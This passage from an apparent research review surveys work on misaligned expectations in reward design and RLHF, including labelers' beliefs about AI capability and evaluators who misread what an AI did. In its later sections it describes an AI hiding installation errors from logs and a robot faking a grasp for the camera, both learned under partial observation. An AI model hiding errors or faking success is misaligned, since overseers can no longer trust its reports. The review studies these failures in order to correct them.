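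Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that their theorem rules out inverse reward design and other methods that look for one reward to fit both environments. This conclusion is too strong if the method can consider richer rewards than the one the human wrote. An AI that used the human's model as the training environment and considered rewards for end states could infer that she wanted the safe state, and so press A. It would still need to know that she had reversed the switches.

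### From a reward back to expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for a common special case, in which the person wants the AI to visit some states and never visit others. She expects it to choose an optimal policy, and it might choose any of them. The AI knows her model and the reward she wrote, but not which states are required or forbidden.

It can rule many states out. If some optimal policy in the human's model visits a state, she can't have forbidden it, or she would not have accepted the reward. Similarly, if some optimal policy avoids a state, she can't have required it. The AI is left with two lists:

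- states that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden;
- states that every optimal policy visits, which may be required.

Reading off the states with low and high rewards would be less reliable. People sometimes use rewards to encourage a particular strategy, and they may give no reward for something they think is bound to happen.

The AI builds the lists with *linear programs*, which find the best value of a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the occupancy frequencies *x*(*s*, *a*), which measure how often the AI takes action *a* in state *s*. They must satisfy

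Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = δ(*s*, *s*₀) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) *T*(*s*′, *a*′, *s*),

where δ is 1 for the starting state *s*₀ and 0 for any other. In words, the AI's visits to a state must equal its starts there plus its discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The value of a policy is the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) times the reward, so the AI can consider only optimal policies by fixing that sum at its highest possible value. For each state, one program looks for the optimal policy that visits it most. If the answer is zero visits, the state goes on the first list. Another program looks for an optimal policy that never visits the state, and if there isn't one, the state goes on the second list.

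Another program switches to the AI's model and looks for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. It gives each state a variable for how far the policy falls short, and minimizes the total. If the total is zero, the AI has a suitable policy. Otherwise, the AI asks whether it needs to avoid or visit a state that has a shortfall. It makes the requirement binding if it is confirmed, drops it if not, and tries again. In the published program, the frequency of a required state plus its shortfall only has to be at least zero, which is always true. The lower bound would have to be a small positive number to make the AI visit the state.

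Suppose a user rewards a warehouse robot for reaching a desk. She knows of one route, through an aisle, but doesn't know that the robot can ride a moving walkway. The aisle and the desk go on the list of states that may be required, and the walkway goes on the list of states that may be forbidden. If a fallen shelf blocks the aisle, the robot asks whether it must go through the aisle and whether it must avoid the walkway. If she says no to both, it takes the walkway.

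If the aisle is clear, the robot uses it without asking, even if the walkway would be ten times faster. The last program does not include the reward, so speed doesn't affect the robot's choice. This is safe, but the user never benefits from the ability she didn't know about, and nothing corrects her belief.

### Tests on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with four grid sizes for each and five random versions of each size. The simulated person was wrong about something different in each kind. The baseline was a modified form of inverse reward design.

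| Grid world | What the simulated person gets wrong | Mean questions asked by the algorithm | Mean expectations violated by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | does not know the robot can use it | 2.2 to 14.25 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | where they are | 2.4 to 11.75 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Four rooms | which doors the robot can use | 1.4 to 4.44 | 1 to 1.42 |
| Puddle | where the different kinds of terrain are | 2.44 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
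| Maze | which paths are open | 1.66 to 7.5 | 1 to 1.46 |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest average across grid sizes. The 14.25 comes from an 11-by-11 grid with 121 states, so the algorithm queried only a small fraction of them. The algorithm took less than four minutes per problem on average. An older method based on queries about possible side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

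The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative. The researchers skipped that method's inference step and gave the baseline the two lists their own algorithm had produced. The baseline assigned high rewards to one list and negative rewards to the other. It could not ask questions, while their algorithm could and always received a correct answer. The violations therefore show mainly that questions help when two sets of possible expectations conflict. They do not show how the original method would have done, or whether inferring expectations is better than inferring rewards.

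These tests also attached rewards only to states, whereas the switch proof needs rewards for actions. The tests are evidence that a person's mistaken model can make a reward misleading, but they don't measure how often she would face a task for which no acceptable reward works.

### Knowing what the person believes

The algorithm's guarantee that it will not violate the person's expectations depends on the AI having an accurate version of the human's model. Suppose the warehouse robot wrongly assumes that its user knows about the walkway. In its version of her model, the fastest route uses the walkway, so it concludes that she can't have forbidden it. It then rides the walkway without asking, even if she would have objected. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the human's model from behavior, but in their tests they gave the model to the algorithm.

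The answers are another weak point because they came from a program that checked each question against the true expectations, not from people. A real user might misunderstand which state the AI was asking about, or answer without knowing what using the walkway would involve.

A third gap concerns how well the person thinks the AI plans. The planning function can represent this belief, but Mechergui and Sreedharan set aside the case where people think an AI less capable than it is, though they note that this may happen often. Underestimating the AI can cause trouble even when the person understands the task perfectly. Suppose a user believes that a robot looks only three steps ahead. She wants it to reach a desk six steps away, so she gives it 10 points for arriving, which ends the task. To get it started, she adds 1 point for each time it reaches a doorway halfway there. She expects the robot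 to head for the doorway, then see the desk within range and go to it. But a robot that plans far ahead does better by stepping out of the doorway and back in forever, which is worth about 50 points with a discount factor of 0.99.

An appendix to *Expectation Alignment* relaxes the planning function differently, by allowing policies that are good but not optimal. The AI must then list a state as possibly forbidden if at least one sufficiently likely policy avoids it, and as possibly required if at least one such policy visits it. Many states could be on both lists, and the AI would probably have to ask many more questions.

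### Later work

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the AI knows the human's model exactly. Instead, the AI starts with a set of models that the human might have. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the city center. She may want to do both, but she doesn't mention them, because every route she can imagine includes them. A state that every path to the goal must pass through is called a *bottleneck*.

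The AI collects the bottlenecks of all the models and finds which combinations it can visit on the way to the goal. It first asks about any bottlenecks it cannot reach, because it needs those answers to determine whether a suitable route exists. To choose the remaining questions, it solves a separate MDP in which each action is a question. On 4-by-4 grids, it needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a method that asked about every bottleneck. On 8-by-8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but one stage of the computation took more than five minutes.

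Tulli and colleagues point out that the set of models can always include every possible one. That would guarantee that the set contains the right model, but any state is a bottleneck in some model, so the AI would have to treat every state as a possible requirement. The method reduces the number of questions the AI asks only if the AI already knows a good deal about what the person might believe. It also covers only states that the person wants the AI to visit, and the researchers left tests with people for future work.

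Another approach changes the robot's environment instead of asking questions. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a person who tells a greenhouse robot to water some plants, expecting it to use a watering can. She doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot uses the hose and sprays water onto the hot lamps, which shatter and start a fire. Moving the hose out of reach beforehand would have prevented this.

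They measure the mismatch as the set of facts that are true in only one of two final states, the one she expects and the one the robot produces. Her exact plan may be unknown, so they compute the largest and smallest mismatch over all the plans that would work in each model. A designer can then look for the cheapest changes that bring both numbers below chosen limits. If the largest mismatch comes from a plan that nobody would expect, the designer could make unnecessary changes. The method also requires knowing the human's model.

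In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can work out the missing parts of a goal. They created 500 planning problems in which a person had false beliefs about the starting state and the AI had received only part of her goal. Each language model was given the person's model, her plan and the AI's model, and had to list her whole goal. The prompt asked for an answer, and none of the language models asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, they did ask questions, and another language model answered as the user.

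The questions had mixed effects. On block-stacking problems, the share of goals that Google's Gemma identified exactly rose from 13% to 42%. On rover problems, the share for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37%. After the questions were answered, 36% of Qwen's responses included goals that the person did not have, up from 11%. These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones might do better.

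The simulated user sometimes listed the missing goals, which left little to infer, and sometimes gave false information. It also received only the true goals and the questions, without the false beliefs that had made the original instruction incomplete. A real user would still have those beliefs when answering.

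## Preference labels that depend on the AI's expected ability

Developers can also use RLHF for tasks with many steps. A *labeler* watches two short clips of an AI at work and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward or a policy that fits many such choices. The clips usually stop before the task ends, so the labeler may also be thinking about what the AI would do next. If she expects it to do well, she may choose a bold start, and if she expects it to blunder, a cautious one. Her capability belief can therefore affect her choice even when she sees the clips correctly. (Labelers who misread what happened are a separate problem.)

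### Three ways to compare two clips

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose the reward is −1 for each minute of driving, +100 for arriving, and −100 for driving off the cliff, which ends the trip. A labeler sees a five-minute clip of each road. Both clips start at the same fork and end with the car safely on the road. The rest of the trip takes five minutes on the short road and 25 on the longer one.

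The usual models of labelers give each clip a score. The probability that she prefers clip 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(score₁ − score₂))),

where a larger α means fewer random choices. The models differ in how they calculate the score.

The most common one adds up the rewards in each clip, Σ *r*ₜ. Both clips score −5 because both show five minutes of driving, so the labeler has no preference.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose scoring clips by *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of optimal play. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the expected future reward from state *s* if the AI plays optimally, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) the same if it first takes action *a*. The regret of a clip is

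Σ [*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

and its score is minus this number. A car that drives perfectly earns 90 in total by the cliff road and 70 by the inland road. The cliff clip therefore has a regret of 0 and the inland clip a regret of 20, so the labeler tends to choose the cliff.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. They also proved that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the right optimal policies, which is not guaranteed for choices based on summed reward. But their model assumes that labelers can recognize optimal play, and it scores each clip as if the AI will play optimally afterwards.

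Dandekar and colleagues replace optimal play with the policy that the labeler imagines the AI will follow after training. If *b* is that policy, a clip's score is

Σ [*Q*ᵇ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*ᵇ(*s*ₜ)],

where *Q*ᵇ and *V*ᵇ are the expected future rewards if the AI follows *b*. Suppose the labeler thinks the car has a 30% chance of going over the edge just before the end of the cliff road. That road is then worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 110 = 30 to her, so she prefers the inland road, which is worth 70. She would prefer the cliff road only if she put the chance below 10%.

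This formula leaves out part of the danger. When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum simplifies to the reward within the clip plus the expected reward after it, minus a constant for the starting point. The labeler's belief about the car therefore affects only the expected reward after the clip. If a clip showed the car driving all the way past the cliff, the formula would give it the same score whether she thought the car was skilled or lucky, even though a car trained to repeat that drive might fall.

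If each action has only one possible outcome and both clips start in the same place, the three models disagree only when more can happen after the clips end. If outcomes are random, summed reward can differ from the other two even when nothing follows. It ranks a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket above a clip of someone buying a losing one, while the other two models score both clips the same because the decision to buy was the same. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences between such models. The differences matter more for agents that work through long tasks. For example, an engineer who compares the first ten minutes of a complete rewrite with the first ten minutes of a small patch has to guess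 whether the agent could finish the rewrite.

### The best belief to label from

Labeling as if the AI will act perfectly can produce a worse AI. If the trained car will always have a 30% chance of falling, a label in favor of the cliff road leads to an average result of 30, when the inland road would give 70. Underestimating the AI can also lead to a worse result. If the labeler expects a 30% chance of falling and the real chance is 1%, the car takes the inland road and gets 70 instead of 88.

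Dandekar and colleagues therefore define the ideal belief as the one whose labels, for a fixed set of clips to compare, lead to the best trained policy. If the AI can learn any policy and receives unlimited labels without mistakes, the labeler should assume perfect play. If the labels are noisy, the neural network is weak or the hardware is clumsy, she may do better to assume weaker play. They present this ideal as a theoretical reference point, since finding it could require knowing in advance how training will turn out.

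A belief can be ideal in this sense without being accurate. As with the supervisor's decision earlier, an error changes the label only if it moves the estimated chance of falling across the 10% threshold.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. They assume that each clip is one step long, that labels contain no random mistakes, and that the policy is *tabular*, meaning it stores a separate choice for each state. They also assume that training produces a policy that makes a definite choice in each state and respects every label. The argument has three steps:

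1. In each state, the trained AI takes the action with the highest value according to the labeler's belief.
2. Suppose her belief matches the ideal one except that she overrates one action in one state by *d*. The AI switches to that action only if its value was within *d* of the best, so it loses at most *d* each time it takes it.
3. At worst, the AI is in that state at every step. With a discount factor of γ, its total loss is at most *d* + γ*d* + γ²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − γ).

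If *d* is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20. An appendix gives a tighter limit that depends on how often the AI visits the state. If the AI spends 5% of its discounted time there, the limit falls to 1.

Step 2 has a gap. The action is within *d* of the best according to the ideal belief, but the loss depends on what the trained AI will actually do. These match if the ideal belief accurately predicts the trained AI's behavior. Dandekar and colleagues describe the belief as accurate, but their definition requires only that it lead to the best policy.

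A version of the paper's own example shows that this matters. An AI chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one that leads to a second choice, where one action wins 1 and the other loses 1. Labels cover both choices, so the trained AI will always win if it reaches the second. A labeler who expects it to win 51% of the time prefers the risky option, which leads to the best policy, so her belief counts as ideal. A labeler who expects 49% prefers the safe option. With γ at 0.9, the two labelers value the risky option at 0.018 and −0.018, so *d* is 0.036 and the loss should be at most 0.36. But the second labeler's AI gets 0 instead of 0.9, a loss of 0.9. If the ideal belief has to be accurate, *d* is 0.918 and the limit is 9.18, well above the actual loss.

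When there are several errors, the paper uses the largest one in the same formula. This works if each state contains only one error. But if the labeler overrates one action by *d* and underrates the best action in the same state by *d*, the AI can lose 2*d* at each step, so the limit doubles.

The assumptions also exclude the cases that motivated the theory, such as a car that can never learn to drive well. Step 1 requires labels that determine the best action in every state. If the labeler assumes perfect play, an AI that follows all those labels will play perfectly, so the labeler's belief is already ideal. An appendix allows for noisy labels, but its bound also depends on how much is at stake in the state. In a neural network, a label about one state can change behavior in others, and Dandekar and colleagues studied this case experimentally.

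### A grid with cliffs

The experiment used a 7-by-7 grid with two cliff squares on the straight line between the start and the goal. The reward was 200 for reaching the goal and -200 for falling off a cliff. The agent had a fixed probability, called its noise level, of making a random move instead of the one it chose. Simulated labelers, each with a belief about the noise level, compared clips from 100 random journeys. The researchers then trained agents on these labels.

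| Labeler's belief about noise | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief led to the highest average return in three of the four columns. With no noise, the average return was 7.92 for a correct belief and between 1.71 and 3.49 for wrong beliefs. With noise of 0.5, it was −7.36 for a correct belief and −8.45 for a belief in perfect control. Labelers who expected perfect control favored routes near the cliffs, and the noisy agents often fell off.

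But when the noise was 0.1, a correct belief led to a return of only 1.47, while a belief in perfect control led to 3.11. So the accurate belief can differ from the one that gives the best training result, in practice as well as in the definition. One possible reason is that good and bad moves differ more in value when the labeler imagines perfect control, which would make her labels more informative.

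Returns also did not fall steadily as beliefs moved further from the truth. For the noisiest agent, a belief of 0.1 gave the lowest return, although 0 was further off. Overall, underrating a capable agent reduced returns more than overrating a clumsy one. Wrongly expecting noise from the perfect agent reduced the return by at least 4.43, while expecting perfect control from the noisiest agent reduced it by 1.09. A labeler who had no idea which of the four agents she was training would do best on average by assuming perfect control, with a mean return of −0.37 compared with −2.09 for the next best belief. A different grid, such as one with more cliffs, could easily reverse this, but these results don't support a general rule that labelers should expect less of an AI.

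### Priming labelers with a video

The simulated labelers followed the belief-based model by design. To test whether real labelers' beliefs affect their choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car before asking for labels. One group saw the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

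Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. For example, the faster car overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road while the other stayed behind it. The researchers collected data from 259 people and analyzed 46 in each group.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video did (*p* = 0.015). The researchers call the difference small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a delta of this size would mean that a random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than one from the safe group about two times in three.

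Neither group differed detectably from people who saw no video (*p* = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for safe driving). The paper later says that a single priming video shifted preferences significantly, but it found a difference only between the two opposite videos. With 46 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect of either one.

The crash video may also have made people think about danger in general, without changing their view of this car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated how safe their answers made the car sound. Ratings were lower after the video, but anyone who has just watched a car crash is likely to mention crashing. Showing another group a crash by an unrelated car would help separate the two explanations.

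The filtering is another reason for caution. To stay in the study, participants had to strongly prefer good driving in two obvious comparisons and say they were extremely confident. The quality checks removed 113 of the 259 people, and the researchers dropped eight more at random to make the groups equal. They then averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence because, in their experience, low confidence on online platforms often means that someone is rushing or not paying attention.

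That is a reasonable concern, but confidence may depend on which video people saw. Suppose everyone prefers the cautious clip in 9 of the 15 pairs. If people who saw the crash are extremely confident about 6 of those choices and 2 of the others, 75% of their remaining answers are cautious. If people who saw safe driving are extremely confident about 4 of those choices and 4 of the others, only 50% are. The groups would then appear to have different preferences when they differed only in which choices they felt sure about. The filter could also hide a real effect, since beliefs about the car should matter most in close comparisons, where people are least sure.

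Dandekar and colleagues call their analysis conservative because they used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The correction protects against chance findings but not against selection bias. In other preference data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An analysis of every answer from everyone who passed the attention checks would show how much the driving result depends on the confidence filter.

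### Telling labelers about an AI's limits

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about an AI's known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest showing labelers the AI's current behavior between rounds of training. They warn developers to choose representative examples, because hiding failures would manipulate labelers.

Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that general information may not be enough. Displaying each clip's regret beside it moved people's choices closer to the regret model. Teaching people to calculate regret also worked when they labeled clips from the task they had trained on. When they labeled clips from a different task, the training had no detectable effect on how closely they followed regret, perhaps because it had tired them out. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" also made little difference.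 These later experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and people already followed regret fairly well without help, which left less room for improvement.

A labeler who is told that a car makes wide turns has to work out what this means for each clip, much as the people had to apply their training to a new task. A specific forecast beside the clip, such as "the car completes this maneuver 7 times in 10", might help more.

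Showing labelers the AI's current behavior carries another risk, because they need to predict how it will behave after training. Early in training, a car may be bad at overtaking because it hasn't learned how. If labelers see this and keep choosing clips in which it stays behind, it may never learn. The safest limits to tell labelers about are those that training can't remove, such as the turning circle.

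A different approach is to design the algorithm to allow for labelers' mistakes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a clip as Σ *r*ₜ + *V*(*s*_T), where *V*(*s*_T) is the labeler's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward that will follow the clip's final state. The algorithm learns both *r*, which represents her goals, and *V*, which reflects her beliefs. In the paper's example, a person wants an agent to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that if the agent leaves the left side of a grid, it will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which the agent moves left. An algorithm that uses regret and has a correct model of the grid infers that she wants the agent on the left, while Marklund and Van Roy's algorithm can attribute her choice to a mistaken *V*.

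Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, any *r* and *V* that fit all of a labeler's choices between clips give the right goals. One axiom requires the labeler to expect that nothing in a clip will have a permanent effect. This excludes a fatal drive off a cliff, unless the car starts a new trip afterwards. When the method applies, the labeler's opinion of the car's driving matters much less. The algorithm learns that she wants to arrive quickly and safely. The car can then choose the road using its own estimate of how likely it is to fall, though that estimate can also be wrong.

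## Feedback on behaviour the evaluator has misread

An evaluator can also misread what an AI did in the clip she is judging. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that people tried to train to grasp objects by choosing between pairs of short videos. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

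The evaluators made sensible choices given what they thought they saw. The robot's training went wrong because the algorithm treated those choices as judgments of what the hand had really done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of the behavior the evaluator believed she saw. A vote for the video of the hovering hand would then count as a vote for grasping. Dandekar and colleagues studied a different mistake, in which labelers misjudge what the AI will do after the clip ends.

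### What training learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens without this correction. Their evaluator sees only part of what the AI does, like a ChatGPT user who rates an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. When she sees an observation *o*, she gives a probability *B*(*s* | *o*) to each full sequence of events *s* that might have produced it. If *G*(*s*) is the value of that sequence to her, her score for the observation is

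Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*),

and she chooses between observations using the usual formula for noisy choices. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it gives each sequence the score of its observation. It then trains the AI to do whatever looks best.

Suppose an AI installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The installation works half the time. To her, a success is worth 6, an error that appears in the log is worth −2, an error that the AI hides is worth −4, and no attempt is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the AI hid an error or that it never tried. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that it hid an error, she scores an empty log at −1. An AI that reports its errors appears to average 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, while one that hides them appears to average 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, though its true average is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4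 = 1. If she put the chance above 50%, training would favour reporting errors.

Her 25% is a belief about the AI's policy. If she knew that this AI always tried to install the software and always hid its errors, she would score an empty log at −4, and hiding the errors would gain the AI nothing. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment would judge the policy's average performance correctly, though they call this case unrealistic.

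They name two ways training can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the AI gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

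Lang and colleagues consider a learned policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. They prove that, if each sequence always produces the same observation, evaluators must on average overestimate the learned policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. This is because a policy's apparent performance minus its true performance equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and this difference is larger for the learned policy. The result extends to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that RLHF with partial observations or hurried evaluators can teach language models to deceive.

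### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers knew *B*, they could look for values that would explain the evaluator's choices given her beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator, giving the algorithm her exact beliefs. The AI had to install two packages, and the evaluator saw a log. Errors from CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips, appeared in the log unless the AI hid them. NumPy, a mathematics package, produced no output after a successful installation unless the AI requested a long log, which the evaluator disliked.

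| Package | What the evaluator thinks if the log has no message | Standard RLHF learned to | RLHF that knew her beliefs learned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% chance of a hidden failure | hide errors | hide errors |
| CUDA | 90% chance of a hidden failure | install with normal logging | skip the installation (optimal) |
| NumPy | 90% chance of a successful installation | skip the installation | install with normal logging (optimal) |
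| NumPy | 10% chance of a successful installation | install with a long log | install with normal logging (optimal) |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. But Lang and colleagues attribute its success with CUDA to luck, because their theory predicts that the feedback in both CUDA cases is not enough to determine what the evaluator wants.

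A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees a success, and her choices imply that a success is worth 6. It could be worth 6 to her in both cases, or 12 with hiding and 0 without. No comparison of logs could distinguish these two possibilities, and an AI that inferred the second would learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues give an example in which values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

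They also doubted that people form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment and suggested modeling only the features that matter to the person. Lang and Forré built their theory on features.

### A model of what the person thinks she saw

Lang and Forré's *human belief model* has four parts:

- a set of features, such as "the hand grasped the object";
- the true features λ(ξ) of each *trajectory* ξ, a full record of what happened, written as a list of numbers;
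- the features ε(*o*) that the person believes are present when she sees observation *o*, written in the same way;
- a set *V* of allowed values, where each *v* in *V* gives every feature a weight.

The true value of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum of its features, λ(ξ) · *v*. The person's score for an observation *o* is ε(*o*) · *v*. Both use the same weights *v* because she wants the same things whether or not she has understood what happened.

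The robot hand needs two features, "grasped" and "hovering". Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so the evaluator also sees clips of an idle arm, which she values at 0. Each pair in this table gives the amounts of grasping and hovering, in that order.

| What happened | True features | Believed from the front | Believed from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
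| Hovering | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Idle arm | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Suppose the evaluator sees only the front camera's view and prefers an apparent grasp to an idle arm 88% of the time. With α at 1 in the choice formula, an apparent grasp scores 2 more than an idle arm. Standard RLHF also gives a value of 2 to clips where the hand only hovers in front of the object, because they look like grasps from the front. If the robot can hover every time but succeeds in only half of its attempts to grasp, hovering appears to earn 2 on average and trying to grasp only 1, so the robot learns to hover.

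The belief model attributes all of those choices to grasping, so grasping has a weight of 2. The weight of hovering could be anything, because she never believed she was seeing it. An AI that used this model would know that it had no evidence for or against hovering.

Suppose she also sees some clips from the side, where she recognizes hovering and prefers it to an idle arm only 27% of the time. Hovering then has a weight of −1. This weight applies to every clip of hovering, including the ones she praised when she saw them from the front. She does not have to watch those clips again, but the algorithm needs information about which clips show hovering.

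### What feedback leaves open

The same reasoning works for any set of features. Write *E* for the map that turns weights into the person's scores for all observations, and Λ for the map that turns them into the true values of all trajectories. Suppose two sets of weights, *v* and *v*′, would lead to exactly the same feedback. Then *Ev* = *Ev*′, so *E* sends their difference *v* − *v*′ to zero. If *V* is a linear space, that difference is also in *V*. The true values can therefore differ by anything in

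Λ(ker *E* ∩ *V*),

where ker *E* is everything that *E* sends to zero. Lang and Forré call this set the *ambiguity*. With the front camera alone, *E* sends the weights (0, *c*) to zero for any *c*, and Λ turns them into a change of *c* in the value of every hovering clip.

A belief model is *complete* if the ambiguity contains only zero, so that any change to the weights that doesn't affect her feedback doesn't affect the true value of any trajectory either. The side camera makes the robot example complete. A restriction on her values could do the same. If the designer knew that a fake grasp was exactly as bad as a real one was good, every allowed *v* would have the form (*c*, −*c*), and the front camera would be enough.

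A model can be complete even if the person never sees a trajectory correctly. If any weights are allowed, the model is complete as long as every list of true features is a weighted sum of lists she has believed. Suppose the side view makes her believe a hovering hand is half grasping and half hovering, or (0.5, 0.5). Doubling that and subtracting the (1, 0) she believes when she sees a grasp gives (0, 1), the true features of hovering. If she scores the side view at 0.5 and the grasp at 2, then hovering must be worth 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.

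A worse view still gives the right answer in principle, but the result becomes very sensitive to mistakes about her beliefs. Suppose she sees hovering from the side as (0.95, 0.05), so she scores it at 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85. If the designer wrongly assumes (0.9, 0.1), the algorithm solves 1.8 + 0.1*x* = 1.85 and concludes that she values hovering at 0.5, when she actually values it at −1. Lang and colleagues proved for their earlier model that, if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But their limit on the error grows as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous, and "small enough" could be a very strict condition.

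Lang and Forré give an example in which the evaluator does not detect a vulnerability in code. A designer might ask her about short programs in which she does recognize that kind of vulnerability. The algorithm could estimate from her choices how much she minds it, then apply that weight to longer programs in which she misses it. This works only if she minds the vulnerability equally in both settings, or if the features describe whatever causes the difference.

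### Covering the person's model

The designer is unlikely to know exactly which features a person uses, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement with what they call *covering*. One belief model covers another if, whatever values the person might have, it contains allowed weights that reproduce both the true value of every trajectory and the person's score for every observation.

If a designer's model is complete and covers the person's own model, the designer can use any weights in it that fit the person's feedback. Because the model covers the person's, some weights both fit the feedback and give the true values. Any other weights that fit can differ from these only in ways that don't affect the feedback, and because the model is complete, those differences don't affect the values the weights give either.

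They also show that covering holds if a *linear translation* turns the designer's features into the person's. Suppose the designer uses "grasped", "hovering to the left" and "hovering to the right", while the person thinks only of grasping and hovering. The person's hovering feature is the sum of the designer's last two features. If the person gives grasping a weight of 2 and hovering a weight of −1, the designer's weights should be 2, −1 and −1, and these must be among the allowed values.

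The same translation has to work for both what happened and what she believes. It can also fail if the designer's features are too simple. Suppose they are "the hand touched the object" and "the object rose", and she counts a grasp only if both happened. Neither has value to her alone, so the weights on both features must be zero, which wrongly makes a real grasp worth nothing. The designer would need to add a feature for both happening together.

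Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the person's own features, but it also tends to increase the ambiguity. In the example with left and right, suppose the side camera shows the evaluator only hands that hover to the left. The designer's model then leaves the weight of hovering to the right undetermined, even though the person doesn't distinguish left from right. In the extreme, a model with a separate feature for every trajectory could represent any values, but what it learned about one trajectory might have no bearing on any other.

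### Building the model from a foundation model

Foundation models are large AI models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In their abstract, Lang and Forré propose, in what they call a preliminary proposal, using the internal representations of adapted foundation models to mimic evaluators' beliefs. These representations are lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes input.

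Such a system could work in three stages. First, the designer gives one copy of the model the full record of what the AI did, and that copy's internal representation serves as λ. Next, the designer takes a second copy, adapted to think like the evaluator, and gives it only what she saw. This copy's representation serves as ε. Finally, an algorithm finds weights that turn ε into scores that match her feedback, and applies the same weights to λ.

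Nobody would have to name the features in advance. But the person's concepts must be linear functions of the representations, and the adapted copy must make the same mistakes she does. If the copy detected that the robot's hand was hovering and she did not, the algorithm would take her praise as evidence that she liked hovering. Her feedback would also have to be varied enough to determine the weights, and with thousands of numbers in the representation, many different sets of weights could fit the same feedback.

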